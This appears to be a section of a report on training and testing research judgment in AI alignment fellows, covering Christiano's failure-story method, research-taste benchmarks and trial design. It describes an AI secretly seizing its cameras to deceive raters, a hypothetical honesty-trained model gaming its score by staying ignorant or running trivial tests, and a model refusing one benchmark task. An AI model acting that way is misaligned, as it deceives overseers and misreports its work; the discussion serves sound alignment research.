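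2. Look for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment.
3. Fill in the details. If they contradict each other, go back and try another story.
4. If the story holds together, change the algorithm or add an assumption, and start again.

Christiano's first example is an AI system that predicts what its cameras would show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions that lead to highly rated ones. In the failure story, the system has a better model of the world than the people do, and it finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show everyone a pleasant fiction, which would be rated higher than any real future. Christiano then has to propose an algorithm that doesn't reward such plans.

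The method lets theorists work with simple or extreme cases and consider a very wide range of possible failures, so they don't need to know what future AI will look like. They can find a flaw in a proposal without building a dangerous system. A round of criticism can take an afternoon, whereas an experiment may take months. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story. He thought a failed search would probably still reveal simple situations in which misalignment seems unavoidable.

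Nobody has tested whether researchers who work this way make better decisions. The standard of success is also worrying, because researchers may not think of a story in which a proposal fails even when there is one. A group that shares a blind spot will approve a flawed proposal and still feel that it has been thorough.

Empirical researchers tend to want to test their ideas on a real system much sooner. The AI Alignment Forum's collection of posts on research taste includes both Christiano's post and Lawrence Chan's "Touch reality as soon as possible". Empirical researchers mainly object that only the researcher's own sense of what is plausible constrains the stories. Real AI models often behave in ways that nobody imagined. For example, researchers found emergent misalignment during an experiment with a different purpose. A theorist may also reject a method because of an extreme case that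 would never arise in the systems people build.

Theorists can answer that an experiment on a current AI model may miss a failure that appears only when a system can outwit its overseers, as in the story about the cameras. Carlsmith is also more optimistic about research that people can check, but doesn't think the rest is optional. The two approaches catch different mistakes, so researchers should probably use both to check a safety method meant for much more capable systems.

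Some of ARC's more recent work is easier to check, because researchers can test whether a method fails instead of arguing about whether a failure is plausible. One goal is to estimate a neural network's average output by analysing its internal numbers, and to do this at least as well as running the network on many random inputs. The proposed method has failed if running the network gives a better estimate for the same effort.

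### Two critiques of the honesty experiment

Suppose the honesty training seems to have worked, and the trained AI model reports more of its failures even after the logs are gone. To consider the opposite, the researcher imagines that the same experiment found no improvement, and writes down how they would have explained that result away. They would probably have said that the planted failures made the AI model suspect a test.

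That complaint applies equally to the good result. If the researcher would have insisted on repeating the experiment with ordinary failures before giving up on the idea, they should also repeat it before announcing that the idea works.

Christiano's method requires the researcher to look for a new way the training could fail, beyond the rival explanations already listed. For example, since the training rewards admissions of ignorance, the AI model might learn to stay ignorant. On a long task, it would run fewer tests, then truthfully report that it hadn't checked most of the program. If the researcher counts "I did not check this" as an admission, the AI model's honesty score goes up even though its user learns less.

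The researcher could respond by rewarding the AI model for running tests. In the next story, the model runs forty trivial tests and truthfully reports that they all passed. Having someone other than the model choose the tests would prevent this, and the researcher would then look for another failure.

Neither story shows that an AI model would behave like this. But if the first is right, the trained AI model should run fewer tests than the original, and the researcher can check that by counting the tests in copies of the logs that the AI model never saw.

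### Which practices to borrow

No trial has tested any of these practices on alignment researchers, so the verdicts rely on evidence from other people and tasks.

| Practice | Evidence | Nearest use in alignment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | People judged evidence more evenly. In a related trial, police officers proposed better ways to test their theory but were no more accurate. | Criticise a welcome result as if it had come out the other way | Use routinely, since it takes minutes |
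| Premortem | Students became less confident. There is little evidence about whether plans improved. | Hold one before a long project, with someone who has seen a similar one fail | Use it to find assumptions to test, and don't lower probabilities just because the list is long |
| Assigned devil's advocate | It stimulated less new thinking than sincere dissent. | Ask a teammate to attack the plan | Use only if nobody sincerely disagrees |
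| Sincere dissent | People had more and better ideas, and groups made more correct choices when members held different information. | Show the plan to someone from another camp and ask what result they expect | Best supported for teams |
| Short training against bias | The average benefit was small. The one realistic test of far transfer was promising but not randomised. | A one-day workshop with immediate feedback | Optional, and unlikely to improve the choice of problems |
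| Long practice with a few rules | Gains were large and lasted 16 months on similar questions, among students who chose the class. | Return to one rule in many different papers | Promising for beginners |
| General warnings about bias | They had little or no effect on errors. | A lecture or a list of biases | Skip |
| Failure stories | Nobody has run a trial. | Examine safety methods meant for future AI systems | Use for theory, and test any prediction that current AI models allow |

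## Testing whether the training worked

A fellow who follows the eight-week schedule may score higher at the end without having better judgment. The second list of ideas may have been easier than the first, or the fellow may have learned what one mentor likes. Eight weeks of full-time research would probably teach them something even without the exercises. To find out whether the exercises helped, a programme needs a fair measure of judgment and a comparison group of similar people who didn't do them.

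### Agreement with experts

The quickest measure is whether fellows come to agree with experienced researchers. It may be the only measure available when nobody can check the outcome, which is why Anthropic used it for the TASTE benchmark.

But a fellow can raise this score by picking up the experts' shared habits, good or bad, especially when the same people teach and score. Scorers from other organisations would be better, but even their opinions of an untried idea can mislead. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, AI-written ideas initially got higher ratings than human ideas, but lost that lead after researchers had carried out both.

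### Citations

Citations at least depend on what other researchers did later. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They trained AI models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed.

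Training raised the best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair came from the same senior researcher's group or covered nearly the same topic, so famous names and fashionable topics can't explain the whole improvement.

Parv Mahajan and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with *TastyBench* (2025). They ranked 38 papers on improving the reasoning of language models by how fast each gained citations in its first 15 months. AI models then compared descriptions of the papers' ideas that left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all bad at predicting the ranking, even when told to judge only by likely citations. Gemini did better with the full introductions and methods sections, and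 its ranking then correlated with the real one at .525, but those sections often contain hints of the results. With so few papers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .25 to .72.

The two tests differ in many ways, but it probably matters most that *TastyBench* hid the papers' results. Tong's test used abstracts, which usually say how well a method worked. Someone choosing a project doesn't know the results yet, so *TastyBench* is closer to the real decision. Tong's pairs also had a clear winner, while the papers in *TastyBench* all came from one small area and had at least 20 citations. *TastyBench* included no human forecasters, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

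Citations have other problems as a test of fellows. *TastyBench* warns that they may partly measure a team's computing budget or reputation. Papers also gain citations quickly if many people can reuse the method, so a fellow could score well by working on whatever is already popular. If critics are right that alignment research has drifted towards easy problems, judging fellows by citations would count work on those problems as good taste. And a year after a fellowship, many of its papers will have only just come out, so they will have had little time to be cited.

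Tong and colleagues also trained an AI model to propose ideas that their citation predictor would score highly. Three other AI models rated its ideas above the untrained version's 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. A fellow trained on predicted citations could become very good at writing impressive abstracts without getting better at choosing research that works.

### Results of experiments

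The remaining option is to run the experiments people choose and see what happens. *TasteVal* does this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. In an example task that isn't one of the eight, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, so that a small AI model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

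The person or AI model taking the test describes each experiment, and a fixed coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The agent isn't allowed to suggest ideas, so programming skill matters much less than the choice of experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and paid them to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks. The comparison somewhat favored the experts, because it set their best attempt on each task against an average of the model's attempts.

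The AI model's advantage was mostly speed. Its final scores were only about 14% better than the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. The strongest experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Another AI model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

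A design like this would test fellows' experimental judgment very well, but it would be expensive. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in pay, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. Even if fellows earned half as much as the experts, having 100 of them make one attempt each would cost over $500,000. The score on a single attempt also depends on luck, and a fellow can raise it by patiently tuning settings without understanding why they work.

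The larger problem is that every task comes with a score worth improving, whereas in alignment research, deciding what to measure is often the hardest part. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two AI models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks this could have been chance. The experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden.

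Kanke's *rTaste* uses a design that needs fewer resources. After reading a recent paper, AI agents proposed five small experiments, gave each a probability of passing a threshold they had set, and ranked them. Another agent then tried to run all five, with at most 45 minutes of computing for each, because in ordinary research nobody finds out how the rejected options would have turned out. A programme could ask fellows for five proposals and have a coding agent run them all.

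The AI agents' top choice was more likely than a random pick to be the experiment that three AI auditors valued most. But there was no clear evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had written down first. A good minimum standard for fellows, too, would be that their ranking beats the order in which they thought of the ideas.

Whether a prediction passes can depend on the threshold chosen. In Kanke's study, four groups of agents tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three groups had predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had predicted at least 8 and failed. A fellow could pass every time by setting low thresholds, so the programme should use Brier scores to grade fellows' probabilities instead of counting passes. Somebody would still have to judge how much each result was worth knowing,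 so the test would depend partly on expert opinion.

### Wrong turns as test questions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on real work. Between January and March 2026, its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments where a researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed AI models only the work up to the start of each detour and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

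The best AI model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. But Anthropic had chosen moments where the researcher's decision could have been improved. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the AI models won only about 20%. If 64% and 20% are typical rates, the AI model would win most comparisons overall only if more than two-thirds of all moments were of the first kind. The judge didn't always favour AI suggestions, since they lost most comparisons in the second set, but it may still have favoured them somewhat.

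Moments like these, such as Kwa's confusing week with the circuit-discovery method, would make good questions for people. The fellow would read the notes up to the point where two connections seemed to do the same job as eleven, then write down what they would do next, why, and what they expected to find. Kwa's next step was to write more tests. Researchers who knew the real explanation would compare Kwa's step with the fellow's without knowing which was which, and would probably prefer an answer that examined what the two connections were doing.

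The test should include about as many strong moves as wrong turns. If fellows know that every question comes from a mistake, they can score well by avoiding the obvious next step. The programme should also look for wrong turns in abandoned projects, because Anthropic's moments all came from sessions that recovered, and the worst mistakes may be the ones nobody noticed in time.

A judge who knows how the research turned out can still underrate a sensible step that happened not to work. The record also shows only what the researcher did, so the judge has to guess what would have happened if the researcher had taken the fellow's step. When the step takes little time and compute, a coding agent can try it.

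### A trial for a fellowship

A programme can't measure its effect by comparing its fellows with rejected applicants, because it presumably accepted the people it thought had better judgment. Random assignment within the fellowship avoids this:

1. Every fellow takes a first test before the training begins.
2. The programme pairs fellows with similar scores, preferably under the same mentor, and tosses a coin to decide which one gets the training.
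3. Everyone receives ordinary mentoring. The training group also spends three hours a week on the exercises, while the control group spends that time on research.
4. At the end, everyone takes a second test made up of decisions they haven't seen before.
5. People who don't know which group a fellow belonged to score the answers.
6. Everyone takes a third test, with new questions, a year later.

The control group has to spend the three hours on research because that is usually what fellows would do instead of training. If trained fellows judge better but finish much weaker projects, the exercises may not be worth the time. Fellows with the same mentor will probably talk to each other, and some of the control group may start writing down predictions too, which would make the training look less effective than it is. Assigning whole groups of mentors to different programmes would reduce this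 problem, but the trial would then need many more mentors.

The second test should cover several kinds of decision. It could ask fellows to predict experiments like those they practised on, answer questions about wrong turns taken by unfamiliar teams, and choose between projects. If the trained fellows improve only on the first kind, they have learned only to predict experiments. The programme's organisers should decide in advance which result matters most, or they will be tempted to report whichever one improved.

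Bold and cautious answers should be right about equally often on the test. If the best answer is usually "run another check", people can score well just by being cautious, which may have happened with Sellier's racing case.

Even with names removed, scorers could recognise trained fellows by their style, because those fellows may list rival explanations and give probabilities out of habit. To keep the scorers blind, everyone should fill in the same short form, with one box for the next step and one for the main reason.

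The third test matters because benefits can fade quickly, as they did among Raat's novices. The programme should pay people to return for it and shouldn't offer the exercises to the control group until that test is over.

### How many fellows?

Suppose that untrained fellows make the right choice 60% of the time and the programme hopes to raise this to 70%. The usual formula gives the number of judgments needed in each group:

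n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.1² ≈ 356

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, and the 0.65 is the average of the two success rates.

These judgments have to be independent, as they would be if 356 fellows each answered one question. A real programme would ask each fellow many questions, and a fellow who is good at one will tend to be good at others. The number of judgments must then be multiplied by

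1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per fellow and ρ measures how similar one fellow's results tend to be. If ρ is 0.10, fellows' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The table shows how many fellows each group would need.

| Questions per fellow | ρ = 0.05 (fellows differ by about 11 points) | ρ = 0.10 (about 15 points) | ρ = 0.20 (about 21 points) |
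|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | 356 |
| 10 | 52 | 68 | 100 |
| 20 | 35 | 52 | 86 |
| 40 | 27 | 44 | 79 |

Eighteen fellows answering 20 questions each supply 360 judgments. If the correlation between answers from the same fellow (ρ) is 0.10, those judgments provide only as much information as about 124 independent ones, and the trial would miss a real improvement of 10 points more than half the time.

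Adjusting for fellows' scores on the first test would cut the number of people needed from 52 per group to about 28, if that test also has 20 questions, ρ is 0.10 and fellows' underlying skill is fairly stable. A programme could reach 28 per group by combining two or three small cohorts. It should start with more people than that, since some won't return after a year.

A smaller effect or mistakes in the answer key would increase the number of judgments needed. A rise of 10 points would be large for training of this kind, and detecting a rise of 5 points would take about 1,471 independent judgments per group. If the scorers are right only 80% of the time, a true rise from 60% to 70% looks like a rise from 56% to 62%, and the trial needs about 1,054 judgments per group instead of 356. This is a strong reason to use questions with measured results wherever possible. For choices between projects,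 where expert opinion is the only answer key, a single fellowship probably can't run a large enough trial.

### Which judgments should people still practise?

A programme also has to consider whether AI will soon make the trained skill unnecessary. AI systems already do very well when experiments give a clear answer, even in alignment. Anthropic gave AI agents the problem of getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale AI models.

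AI systems seem weaker at deciding what is worth doing. On TASTE, the best AI model agreed with researchers about which safety proposal was better only 60% of the time. *IdeaTaste* compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what research communities published the following year. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest AI models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. That is a very high standard, which most fellows would also fail to meet. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six AI models did the organisation's own work to the standard it sets for employees.

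Choosing problems is the skill with the least feedback and the weakest evidence that training works. A programme that trained nothing else could spend a lot of time on exercises without ever finding out whether they helped. This is a problem for the view that people should leave experimental design to AI and practise choosing problems, although Anthropic describes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends as human strengths for now.

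The opposing view is that AI will soon catch up here too. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that most progress comes from many small steps, which AI already handles well, rather than from rare brilliant ideas. On that view, a skill that takes people years to learn may lose much of its value before they have learned it. The rapid gains on *TasteVal* make this plausible, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't measure how well AI chooses problems, and they warn that this ability may improve more slowly. They also classified 540 of the AI models' solutions by originality and found no truly new component in any of them. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

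Deciding which results to trust looks like the best skill to train now. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* were still better at it than the AI models, feedback often arrives within days, and people will need it more as AI systems produce more results to check. Fellows could practise on a mix of results that later held up and results that didn't. They could also practise judging scoring rules by asking how an AI agent might get a high score on a safety task without making anything safer. A programme can check some of those answers by letting an agent try them.

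Training should still teach people to design experiments. Chess players seem to need a lot of chess knowledge to refute a bad plan, and someone who has never designed an experiment will probably struggle to find the flaw in one an AI model proposes. But fellows could spend less time on choosing between similar experiments, where AI is already strong.

The trial could help settle this. Fellows would answer half of the test questions alone and half with the help of a current AI model. The model would also answer every question by itself. If trained fellows do better than untrained ones when working alone, but no better when both groups have AI help, the exercises have taught them something the model can already supply. If trained fellows still do better when everyone has AI help, the training is still worth their time.
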